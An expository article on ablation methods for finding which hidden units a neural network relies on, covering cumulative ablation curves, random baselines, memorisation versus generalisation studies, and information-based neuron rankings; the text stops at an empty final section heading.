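# Ablation methods for finding which hidden units a neural network relies on

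## What it means to ablate a hidden unit

Ablation is an experiment in which a researcher switches off some of a trained neural network's internal parts, runs the network on data, and measures how far its performance falls. If an image classifier drops from 95% accuracy to 60% when one part is off, its accuracy depended on that part. But accuracy can stay the same even when the network normally uses the part, because another part may carry the same information. Researchers therefore often switch off more and more parts and plot performance against the number removed. This procedure is called cumulative ablation, and the plot is called an ablation curve.

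A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the output of the layer before. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A neuron computes one number in a layer's list. It multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, slide a small filter of weights across the image, and the grid of outputs from one filter is a feature map. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain attention heads, each of which moves information from some positions in a text to others. The layers of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum at each position that later layers take as input. "Unit" here means a neuron, a feature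 map or an attention head, depending on the experiment.

### The procedure

An ablation experiment has four steps.

1. Choose the units to ablate.
2. Fix the output of each chosen unit at a value that does not depend on the current input, and leave all the weights as they are.
3. Run the network on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in its training.
4. Record the performance and compare it with that of the intact network.

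Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, describe the second step as clamping a unit's activity, and they stress that they change activations, not weights. Changing weights can sometimes have the same effect. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, set all the incoming weights of a neuron to zero in a small network without bias terms (constants added to the weighted sum), so the sum and the neuron's output are always zero. By contrast, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, delete randomly chosen pieces of the weight matrices inside attention layers, which damages many heads without switching any particular head off.

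Clamping a unit also changes the input to every later unit. The measured fall in performance includes these downstream effects, so a large fall does not show that the unit acts on the output directly.

### What the experimenter has to choose

A unit can be a single neuron or a larger part of the network. Morcos and colleagues ablate single neurons in fully connected networks and whole feature maps in convolutional ones. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) work with much larger units, the 256 sub-networks called experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight in each of its 32 layers. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with large units and moving to smaller ones later. A cumulative experiment also needs an ablation order, which is either random or ranked by a score that is supposed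 to track importance.

An ablated unit's output has to be replaced with something, usually zero, the unit's mean over a dataset, its value on a different input (resampling), or a fitted constant. The choice affects what the experiment measures. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The units involved represent the landmark, but they may also represent that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. Zeroing a unit removes all of this information, while giving it the value it would have had on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

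The experimenter must also choose which outcome to measure. Meyes and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 94.6% accuracy, and then ablated the neurons of the larger layer one at a time. Ablating neuron 12 did the most damage, lowering overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but by less than 10 on several others. Ablating neuron 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with the damage mainly on the digit 1. Ablating neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. Overall accuracy alone would have ranked these neurons correctly by total damage, but it would not have shown which digits each ablation affected.

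Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it depends only on whether the top answer is right. An ablation can make the model much less confident in a correct answer without changing accuracy. The loss, which training minimises, reflects this drop in confidence. A third option is to measure the divergence between the output probabilities of the ablated and intact models. Divergence detects any change in these probabilities, including on examples the intact model got wrong, so it shows how much the model's behaviour changed but not whether it got worse.

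### One notation for all of it

The notation in *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) covers every case so far. N is the set of all units under study, and S is any subset of N. v(S) is the network's performance when every unit in N outside S is ablated, with no retraining. Performance can be accuracy, loss or any other score. The intact network has performance v(N), and v(∅) is the performance with every unit in N ablated, typically chance level. N∖A denotes the units of N that are not in A.

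- Single-unit ablation of unit i measures v(N) − v(N∖{i}).
- Cumulative ablation in the order i₁, i₂, i₃ and so on plots v(N), then v(N∖{i₁}), then v(N∖{i₁, i₂}), down to v(∅).
- A set A is necessary to the extent that v(N∖A) falls below v(N).
- A set A is sufficient to the extent that v(A) stays close to v(N).

(For a score such as loss, where lower is better, the signs flip.) The value v(N∖A) determines both whether A is necessary and whether the rest of the units are sufficient. It does not show whether A is sufficient on its own.

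No one can measure v on every subset of a large network's units. A layer of 20 neurons has 2²⁰ subsets, a little over a million, and Ghorbani and Zou studied an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Testing each of n units singly takes n + 1 runs of the network, as does one full ablation curve, so each method measures v on only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ subsets.

The literature also uses "sufficient" in a second sense, which can give different results. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on an altered input and copies in a unit's value from a run on the original input. Heimersheim and Nanda call the unit sufficient if this restores the original behaviour. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head carries "Nobel" forward to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words. Copying in the neuron's value alone restores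 the answer, because that value already contains the result of the head's work. But if every unit except the neuron is ablated, the neuron never receives "Nobel" and the answer is lost. Under the v(S) definition, only the head and the neuron together are sufficient.

### A network with three units

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes and has three hidden units. Units 1 and 2 are duplicates, and unit 3 is a weak detector. Accuracy is 100% if unit 1 or unit 2 remains, 60% if only unit 3 remains, and 50% (chance) if none remain.

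Ablating any one unit does not reduce accuracy. Units 1 and 2 are duplicates, so either can do the job without the other, and ablating unit 3 leaves both in place. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. By that test, applied one unit at a time, none of the three units is necessary. But units 1 and 2 are necessary as a pair, since ablating both lowers accuracy to 60%, and either one alone is sufficient.

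This is redundancy, meaning that the same information is available from several units. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough. Ablating both components then causes a greater loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. Meyes and colleagues used this as their sign of redundancy when they ablated pairs of neurons in the digit network. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both neurons were off. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an AND gate, in which the output needs both components. Ablating either one does the full damage, so the single losses add up to more than the loss from ablating both.

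Cumulative ablation can find duplicate units that single ablations miss, but the result depends on the order in which the units are ablated. Three units can be ablated in six orders, which produce only two different curves.

| Ablation order | None ablated | One ablated | Two ablated | All ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (also 2, 1, 3) | 100 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 3, 1, 2 (also the other three orders) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
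| Mean over all six orders | 100 | 100 | 86.7 | 50 |

Ranking the units by what each achieves alone puts units 1 and 2 at the top and unit 3 at the bottom. Ranking them by single-unit ablation gives no order, because all three tie. With the first ranking, the order 1, 2, 3 ablates the highest-ranked units first. Its curve shows how soon performance breaks when the top-ranked units are removed, which tests whether they are necessary. The order 3, 1, 2 ablates the lowest-ranked unit first, and its curve shows how few of the top-ranked units can perform the task, which tests whether they are sufficient. After two ablations, the highest-first curve is at 60 and the lowest-first curve is at 100. These results are consistent because the top two units are jointly necessary, but one of them is enough.

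Real networks show the same split. Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons and ranked the neurons by Shapley value, a neuron's average effect on performance over all possible orders of removal. They then removed either the top 40 or the bottom 160. In networks trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, accuracy fell to chance without the top 40 and did not change without the bottom 160, so the top 40 were both necessary and sufficient. In the unregularised networks, removing the bottom 160 reduced accuracy only slightly, so the top 40 were nearly sufficient there too. But removing the top 40 left accuracy at about 50%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the bottom 160 held a good deal of usable information that removing them had not revealed.

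### Why the baseline is random

Performance falls as more units are ablated, whatever the ranking, so a falling curve alone is weak evidence about the ranking. The random-order curve provides a baseline. Its value after k ablations, averaged over all orders, is the mean of v over every set of n − k units, so it shows how much damage to expect from ablating k units at random. In the three-unit network, the highest-first curve is 26.7 points below this baseline after two ablations, and the lowest-first curve is 13.3 points above it. All the curves coincide after one ablation, so that point is not evidence for or against the ranking.

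The baseline matters just as much for flat curves. Geiger's *Understanding Neural Networks with Information Theory* describes a layer of 250 neurons in which about 200 were inactive. Most neurons picked at random from such a layer would be inactive, so finding ten or twenty harmless ones is not evidence that a ranking works.

Ghorbani and Zou found a convincing gap between ablating highly ranked filters and ablating random ones in Inception-v3, a classifier of everyday photographs. They ablated each filter by holding its output at its mean. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. However, Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more harm than ablations in later ones, so the top-ranked filters could do more harm than random ones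 merely because more of them are in sensitive layers. A layer-matched random control, which takes the same number of units from each layer as the set under test, rules out that explanation.

A baseline needs more than one random order. In the three-unit network, no single order produces the average value of 86.7. Two of the six orders reproduce the highest-first curve exactly, and the other four reproduce the lowest-first curve. An experimenter who drew one of those two would conclude that the ranking was no better than chance. Averaging ten random orders reduces the standard error at the two-ablation point from 19 points to about 6. Morcos and colleagues used ten random orders and plotted the spread between them. Hütten and colleagues used 100 random configurations at each level of damage, after checking how many were needed for the variance to settle. The spread is worth reporting because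 a wider spread means the result depends more on which units are ablated, and not just on how many.

### Lesions, pruning and the other "ablation study"

Ablation is modeled on the lesion study, in which a researcher damages a region of an animal's brain and observes which abilities suffer. Pierre Flourens did such studies in the nineteenth century. Hütten and colleagues credit Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, with applying the word "ablation" to technical systems. He proposed removing components from a system to find out what each contributed. Artificial networks suit the method better than brains do. Morcos and Barrett (2018) point out in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that an experimenter can delete a single artificial neuron with a precision neuroscientists cannot match. The damage is also reversible, because the weights stay intact.

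Ablation also has origins in pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by removing parts it can do without. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance in *Skeletonization* as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, which is what single-unit ablation measures. Computing this for every unit took a lot of computation, so they estimated it from the slope of the error as a unit's output is reduced slightly. They then removed the least relevant unit, retrained, and repeated. In one test, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, though either of two pairs of features was enough. Their method trimmed the inputs to one of those pairs in all 100 runs. Removing inputs at random would have left one of those pairs 9.5% of the time (2 of the 21 possible pairs), and this comparison is an early example of a random baseline.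 They also noted, with some surprise, that removing a hidden unit often did no serious harm even without retraining.

Pruning aims to produce a smaller network that still works, and it may include retraining, which makes it harder to tell whether the original network relied on the removed units. Meyes and colleagues ablated a quarter of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a large image classifier, and then trained the network further. After one pass through the training data, it was within one percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right label among the five best guesses). This recovery shows that a network can learn the task without those filters, but the original network may still have relied on them.

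The same distinction separates ablation in the sense used here from the "ablation study" found in most machine-learning papers. In an ablation study, researchers train a new network without some design component, such as a layer type or a training trick, and compare it with the full system to see whether the component is worth including. The two methods can disagree about which components matter, as Hütten and colleagues found with DETR, a transformer that locates and labels objects in images. In the original DETR experiments, a version trained without any encoder layers lost only 3.9 points on the standard detection score, so Hütten and colleagues expected the encoder's attention layers to be the least sensitive of the parts they tested. Instead, zeroing half of those layers' attention weights in the trained model lowered its score for placing boxes around objects by 39 points, the largest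 drop of any component. The two figures come from different scores, so they can't be compared directly. A DETR trained without an encoder learns to compensate for its absence, but the finished model had been trained with its encoder intact and had not learned to work without it.

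## Random-order ablation in networks that memorise and networks that generalise

A random-order curve normally serves as the baseline for a ranked one. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues used it to study how a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on examples outside its training data, differs internally from one that has only memorised its training examples. Zhang and colleagues had shown the year before that deep networks can memorise very large datasets. Morcos and colleagues expected memorising networks to lose accuracy sooner under random ablation, and found that they did. They also proposed using the curve to predict how well an ordinary network generalises, but later evidence for this is mixed.

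### Shuffled labels and ten random orders

To force networks to memorise, they shuffled a fraction of the training labels among the images. Each label stayed as common as before, but a shuffled label had nothing to do with its image, so a network could get that example right only by memorising it. They did this with three networks of very different sizes.

| Dataset | Network | Units ablated |
|---|---|---|
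| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 512 neurons | Neurons in both hidden layers |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Convolutional, 11 layers | Feature maps in the last three layers |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | Residual network, 50 layers | Feature maps in the last three layers |

(A residual network is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer.)

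The researchers ablated units by setting them to zero and averaged each curve over ten random orders. They measured accuracy on the training data, because a network trained on random labels has learned nothing that generalises to new images. All the networks had learned their training sets almost perfectly, so every curve starts near 100% and ends at chance. The curves differ only in how soon accuracy falls as more units are ablated.

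For all three datasets, accuracy fell after fewer ablations in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The curves did not always track the fraction of shuffled labels exactly, so the method distinguishes heavy memorisation from none more reliably than it measures how much a network has memorised.

Ablation tests a layer one way, by dividing it into individual units, but a network might store information in a weighted combination of several units. Morcos and colleagues call both a unit and such a combination a "single direction". To test random combinations, they added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, and increased it step by step. Among the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, those trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy sooner.

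### Why memorising should take more units

Their explanation starts from description length, the size of the shortest full description of what a network has learned. If a network has memorised its examples, that description is closer to a list of them, which is longer than a rule that covers them all. Memorising should therefore take up more of the network's capacity, and so more of its units, than learning the rule. A random ablation is then more likely to hit a unit that matters in a network that has memorised.

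Suppose a layer has 100 units, and one network uses 10 of them while another uses 50. After five random ablations, the chance of having lost none of the units it uses is 58% for the first network and 3% for the second. The argument holds only if the memorising network uses a sizeable share of its units, as Morcos and colleagues note. If the layer had 10,000 units and the networks still used 10 and 50, both would almost certainly lose none of the units they use in five ablations.

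On this argument, the fragile network uses many units, and losing almost any of them does some harm. The paper's phrase "reliance on single directions" is therefore easy to misread as meaning that the network depends on only a few units.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) offers some support from within single networks. It counts how many neurons an experimenter must zero to change a network's answer on a given example. For more than 90% of memorised examples, fewer than ten neurons were enough, while correctly labelled examples took significantly more. Removing the neurons behind a mislabelled example also did less damage to other predictions, leaving overall accuracy on average 10% higher than removing those behind a correctly labelled one. The neurons behind mislabelled examples were scattered over many layers. If each memorised example depends on its own few neurons,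 a network with thousands of such examples would have neurons it relies on almost everywhere, and random ablation would soon remove some of them.

### The area under the curve as a predictor

Shuffled labels are an artificial case because they force a network to memorise. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks with the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. They differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The five networks that generalised best withstood random ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

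To compare all 200 networks, they reduced each curve to the area under it, which is larger when accuracy stays high for longer. Networks with smaller areas tended to have higher generalisation error. However, the networks fell into separate clusters, with an abrupt change in robustness between them. The authors thought this might be a by-product of the training procedure. Within clusters, area and generalisation error were still negatively correlated.

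The area needs no test data, so they tried it on two practical tasks. One was early stopping, which means ending training when a network starts to fit its training data at the expense of new data. In an MNIST network, the area began to shrink at the same point in training at which test loss began to diverge from training loss. They also report a Spearman correlation of −0.728 between area and test loss over the course of training. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The paper's text implies that the figure comes from the MNIST network, but the caption of the plot names a CIFAR-10 one.)

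The other task was choosing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step). The area under the curve had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. This was the best of the 48 13% of the time, one of the best five 83% of the time and one of the best ten 98% of the time, compared with about 2%, 10% and 21% for random picks. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was one percentage point below the best available.

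These are strong results for a measure that uses only training data. Morcos and colleagues presented them as a proof of principle on simple datasets and said that harder datasets would need further work.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout randomly ablates a fraction of a network's units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on either true or fully shuffled labels, and then ablated units at random. Both kinds of network lost little accuracy up to the fraction used in training. Beyond it, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those trained on true labels withstood ablation about equally well whichever dropout fraction they had trained with.

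The authors had predicted this pattern. A memorising network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout fraction requires. If three units hold copies, ablating 30% of the units removes all three about 3% of the time, and ablating 60% does so about 22% of the time. A flat early section of the curve may therefore reflect only the dropout used in training, and the later section is more informative about memorisation.

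Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values, across a batch of training examples, to a standard mean and spread. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to random ablation than those trained without it. Morcos and colleagues inferred that batch normalisation discourages reliance on single directions, and suggested that this might help explain why it improves generalisation.

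A network that is robust to ablation may still have memorised a good deal of its training data. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) claims in its title that batch normalisation increases memorisation, and describes the connection between the two as largely unexplored. If the claim is right, batch normalisation can make a network both more robust to ablation and more prone to memorise.

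### Are selective units the important ones?

The same paper asked whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the ones that matter most. Researchers had paid a lot of attention to units that respond to one kind of image, such as "cat neurons". To measure this, Morcos and colleagues borrowed an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activity on the class that excites it most, and μ_−max is its mean activity across all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the same average response to every class, and a score of 1 means a response to one class only. A unit with a low score can still be informative, because it may carry a little information about every class. For example, batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of feature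 maps but raised their mutual information with the class.

They then ablated units one at a time and recorded the effect on test loss, to see whether more selective units were more important. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons did almost no harm when ablated. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating others.

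Depth could explain part of the CIFAR-10 correlation. Selectivity rises in later layers, while ablations do more damage in early ones, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When the correlation was computed separately for each layer, most of the negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed none.

Morcos and colleagues concluded only that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance. Units do differ in importance, and they cited earlier pruning research in which the total size of a filter's weights predicted the damage from removing it. They also suggested that selective units "may actually be *harmful*" to performance, but left this to further work. They noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features that many classes share, such as a shape or texture.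 In their summary for the public, Morcos and Barrett left out most of these qualifications and wrote that cat neurons are no more important than confusing ones.

Even the cautious version is limited by its reliance on ablating one unit at a time. Ablating a selective unit does no damage if another unit duplicates it, as in the three-unit network, but the network may still need one of the two. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, name redundancy across units as a reason single-neuron results may not extend to whole networks. They add that ablating a unit tests only a network that trained with the unit present, so it cannot show whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. Averaging over all classes may also hide a unit's effect, since *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most units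 contribute mainly to a subset of classes.

### Does robustness still predict generalisation?

*AL2* (2020) proposes an additional training loss on a network's activations and adopts the area under the ablation curve as a measure of generalisation. It reports that the areas agreed with its other tests. In one comparison, however, a network with dropout performed similarly on test data with and without the new loss, but had a larger area with it. The larger area may reflect a generalisation advantage that was not yet visible in test accuracy, or something other than generalisation.

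Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of the general idea in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and removed individual weights instead of whole units. For each network, they found how many weights they could set to zero before training loss rose by more than 10%. They then ranked the networks by this robustness and by generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

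With randomly chosen weights, the correlation was 0.584, which means the rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs. But the networks differed in several hyperparameters at once, and the result looks much weaker when only one varies at a time.

| What differed between the networks | Kendall's correlation, random pruning |
|---|---|
| All five hyperparameters | 0.584 |
| Dropout fraction only | 0.626 |
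| Depth only | 0.259 |
| Width only | 0.071 |
| Data augmentation only (training on altered copies of the images) | 0.046 |
| Weight decay only (a penalty on large weights) | 0.042 |

The average of the five single-hyperparameter figures is 0.209, and most of it comes from dropout. This is a reason for caution, because dropout trains a network to withstand random removal and also tends to improve test accuracy, so it can raise both even if robustness contributes nothing to generalisation. Kuhn and colleagues also ran a statistical test meant to separate causes from correlates. Random pruning scored 0.038, against 0.176 for a measure based on how far examples lie from the boundary between classes. They judged a direct causal link between robustness to pruning and generalisation somewhat less likely on this evidence.

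The same doubt applies to the 0.914 reported in 2018. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a contest to predict generalisation, warns that hyperparameters can affect both a network's generalisation and the property meant to predict it. The 192 networks differed in learning rate and batch size, and the 200 identically designed ones still differed in learning rate. If a poor learning rate makes a network both fragile and inaccurate, the area under the curve will predict test accuracy among those networks but may not among others. Kuhn and colleagues varied neither learning rate nor batch size, so their breakdown does not show how much of the 0.914 would remain if both were held fixed. A direct check would hold every hyperparameter fixed and vary only the starting weights and data order.

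Robustness can also change for reasons that have little to do with generalisation. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) randomly ablated image classifiers of different widths and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Wider networks were much more robust than narrow ones when the starting weights had low variance, but width helped far less when the variance was higher. Test accuracy held up as the networks grew wider in both cases. The number of removable units also grew with width in networks trained entirely on random labels, so Casper and colleagues concluded that this growth does not imply generalisation. This is compatible with the 2018 result, which compares networks of the same width, but it means that there is no fixed level of robustness above which a network can be presumed to generalise.

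In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) removed filters at intervals during training and found what looks like the opposite relationship. Networks that lost more accuracy immediately after each removal tended to end up with higher test accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 in one network design and −0.43 in another. These networks went on training and adapted to the damage, which the paper compares to adding noise during training. The result does not conflict with the random-order ablation finding, which concerns robustness measured after training.

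*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) provides more recent support from a very small network, with 256 hidden neurons, that learned to add two numbers modulo 53. The paper studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. Salah and Yevick applied random dropout at different stages of training. After 1,000 passes through the data, test accuracy had started to rise, but even a little dropout reduced it. After about 1,500 passes, when the network generalised, dropout below 20% made almost no difference, and accuracy did not fall substantially until dropout reached about 50%.

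Robustness and generalisation appeared together in this case, but the experiment does not replicate the 2018 one. Salah and Yevick measured test accuracy, which was near zero while the network was only memorising, so ablation could barely lower it. Their curves show that the ability to generalise becomes more robust as it develops. To show that the earlier, memorised solution was more fragile, they would have needed the same curves for training accuracy.

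### What a random order cannot show

A random-order curve measures how fragile the network is as a whole, but it does not identify the units responsible, and very different networks can have the same average curve. For example, one network may depend entirely on a single unit out of 100, while in another all 100 units contribute equally and additively. Ablating a random half of the units reduces the first network to chance half the time, and always removes half of the second network's performance above chance. Averaged over many orders, both curves are the same straight line. The spread between orders distinguishes them, because each of the first network's curves has one sudden drop at a point that depends on the order, while the second network's curves are all identical.

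Changing the order of ablation can even reverse which kind of network looks more fragile. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, ablated feature maps in the last convolutional layer of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each class, they started with the feature maps most active on its images. The more labels they had randomised before training, the more feature maps they had to remove before accuracy on the class fell to chance, so the networks that generalised better lost their accuracy sooner. When they started with the least active feature maps instead, the networks that generalised better kept their accuracy for longer.

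Both results fit the original explanation. If a generalising network recognises each class with a small group of units, ablating that group will quickly disable the class, while random ablation will mostly hit other units. Zhao and Zhang combined the two ranked curves to estimate the generalisation gap. Their estimate had a correlation of 0.979 with the true gap across the 72 networks used to fit it. Those networks also differed in label noise and training settings, so the doubt about hyperparameters that applies to the 0.914 applies here too.

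A single network may contain both memorising and generalising solutions, in which case a random-order ablation curve blends them. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on noisy labels retain an ability to generalise that a separate classifier can recover from their internal activity. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) tries to separate the two solutions in networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong labels. It scores every neuron's importance, then assigns high-scoring neurons to a generalising sub-network and low-scoring neurons to a memorising one. A clean split may not always exist. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that in language models, memorisation of wrong labels depends on the same computations that support generalisation and is spread across many neurons.

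## Ablation ordered by information in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage from ablating it, and they got similar results with mutual information. This is odd, because mutual information measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class, which is what the network has to predict. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) repeated the test with cumulative ablation in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*. They got the same result when they ranked all the neurons of a network together, but when they ranked each layer separately, the more informative neurons were usually more important. They also used the shapes of the ablation curves to guess which layers contain inactive, redundant or synergistic neurons.

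### Three scores for a neuron

Amjad and colleagues reduced each neuron's output to a single bit, T. For a ReLU neuron, T is 1 if the output is positive and 0 if it is zero. For a sigmoid neuron, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5. They then counted how often each value of T occurred with each class Y on held-out images, and used these frequencies as probabilities to compute three scores.

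- Entropy, H(T) = −Σₜ P(t) log₂ P(t), measures how much the bit varies from image to image.
- Mutual information, I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y), subtracts the variation that remains once the class is known.
- KL selectivity is the largest value, over all classes y, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σₜ P(t|y) log₂ [P(t|y) / P(t)]. This divergence measures how far the neuron's behaviour on class y departs from its behaviour overall.

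The following invented neurons belong to a network that sorts images into ten equally common classes. All values are in bits.

| The neuron is active on | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images of five classes, no others | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All images of one class, no others | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 80% of one class, 20% of every other class | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
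| Half the images of every class | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron in the third row is active on 80% of images in its preferred class and 20% of images in each other class, which makes 26% of all images (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The entropy of its activity is 0.83 across all images and 0.72 within any one class, so the mutual information is the remaining 0.10. The divergence is 0.92 for the preferred class and 0.01 for each of the others. Mutual information is the average of these ten divergences and KL selectivity is the largest, so KL selectivity is never lower than mutual information.

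The second row shows why Amjad and colleagues added KL selectivity, which ranks a perfect detector of one class first. Such a detector has less than half the mutual information of a neuron that splits the classes evenly, and it carries less information as the number of classes grows.

### What a score for one neuron can miss

Amjad and colleagues give four examples in which such scores mislead.

In the first case, a ReLU neuron is active on every image. It might output 2 for cats and 9 for dogs, a difference that is useful to later layers, but its on/off bit never changes, so all three of its scores are zero. A neuron that outputs zero on every image gets the same scores.

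In the second, one class is much easier to recognise than the rest. Every neuron in a layer may then reach its largest divergence on that class. Ranking by KL selectivity would keep the best detectors of the easy class and might discard the neurons that distinguish the other classes. The paper suggests keeping the whole list of divergences for each neuron, so an experimenter can choose a set of neurons that covers every class.

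Duplicates cause the opposite problem. Two neurons with identical, informative outputs both score highly, although a network could manage with one of them.

The last example uses the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose an image's class, 0 or 1, is the exclusive-or of two neurons' bits, each of which is 1 on a random half of the images. The two bits together determine the class, but either one alone leaves both classes equally likely, so each neuron has zero mutual information with the class. All of the information is synergistic, and no score computed from one neuron at a time can detect it.

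Ablating neurons in order of their scores can expose some of these errors. If low-scoring neurons are always active or form exclusive-or pairs, ablating them first will do more damage than expected. If high-scoring neurons are duplicates of one another, ablating them first may initially do little damage.

### Networks, orders and tests

The experiments covered five combinations of a dataset and a fully connected network.

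| Dataset | Neurons in each hidden layer | Random initialisations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100, 100 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes) | 100, 100 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST, small network | 20, 20 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250, 500, 250, 500 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, "funnel" network | 1,000, 750, 500, 250 | 35 |

Amjad and colleagues trained each combination with ReLU and with sigmoid neurons. For regularisation, they used L2 (a penalty on large weights), dropout, dropout with batch normalisation, or none. They held back a fifth of the training images to compute the scores and measured accuracy on separate test images, so a ranking could not look good just by fitting the images used to make it. Unless stated otherwise, they ablated neurons by setting their outputs to zero.

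Each score gives two ablation orders, lowest first and highest first, which the authors compare with a random order. They report the mean gap, which is the accuracy after ordered ablation minus the accuracy after the same number of random ablations. They use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the gap is consistent across networks. The test ranks the gaps, one per network, by absolute size and measures whether the ranks of the positive and negative gaps balance out.

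The p-value 7.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ appears repeatedly in the results. It is the smallest value that the test's usual large-sample formula can give for 50 pairs, and it occurs when the gap has the same sign in all 50 networks.

### Ranking the whole network at once

If high scores mark important neurons, ablating the lowest-scoring neurons first should do less harm than ablating at random, but it did not when both hidden layers were ranked together. In MNIST networks with ReLU neurons and L2 regularisation, ablating the 101 neurons with the lowest entropy was 0.19 percentage points worse than random ablation, not a detectable difference (p = 0.93). In those trained with dropout, it was 51.2 points worse (p = 7.55 × 10⁻¹⁰). Ranking by KL selectivity made little difference. In FashionMNIST networks trained with dropout, ablating the lowest 125 neurons was 0.3 points better than random ablation (p = 0.78).

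These results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues, but Amjad and colleagues give a different explanation. On MNIST, all three scores were generally higher in the second layer than in the first, whatever the activation function or training method. With dropout, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any second-layer neuron. Ablating the lowest-scoring neurons first therefore removed almost the whole first layer before it reached the second.

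If all 100 first-layer neurons in a network of this kind output zero, the second layer receives the same input for every image, so the network gives every image the same answer, however the neurons were ranked. After 101 random ablations, about half of each layer still works. The gap of 51.2 points therefore comes mostly from where the ablated neurons are, and does not show whether entropy picks out the important neurons within a layer. A random control that ablated the same number of neurons in each layer would also have removed nearly all of the first layer, and its accuracy would have collapsed too.

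### Ranking within one layer

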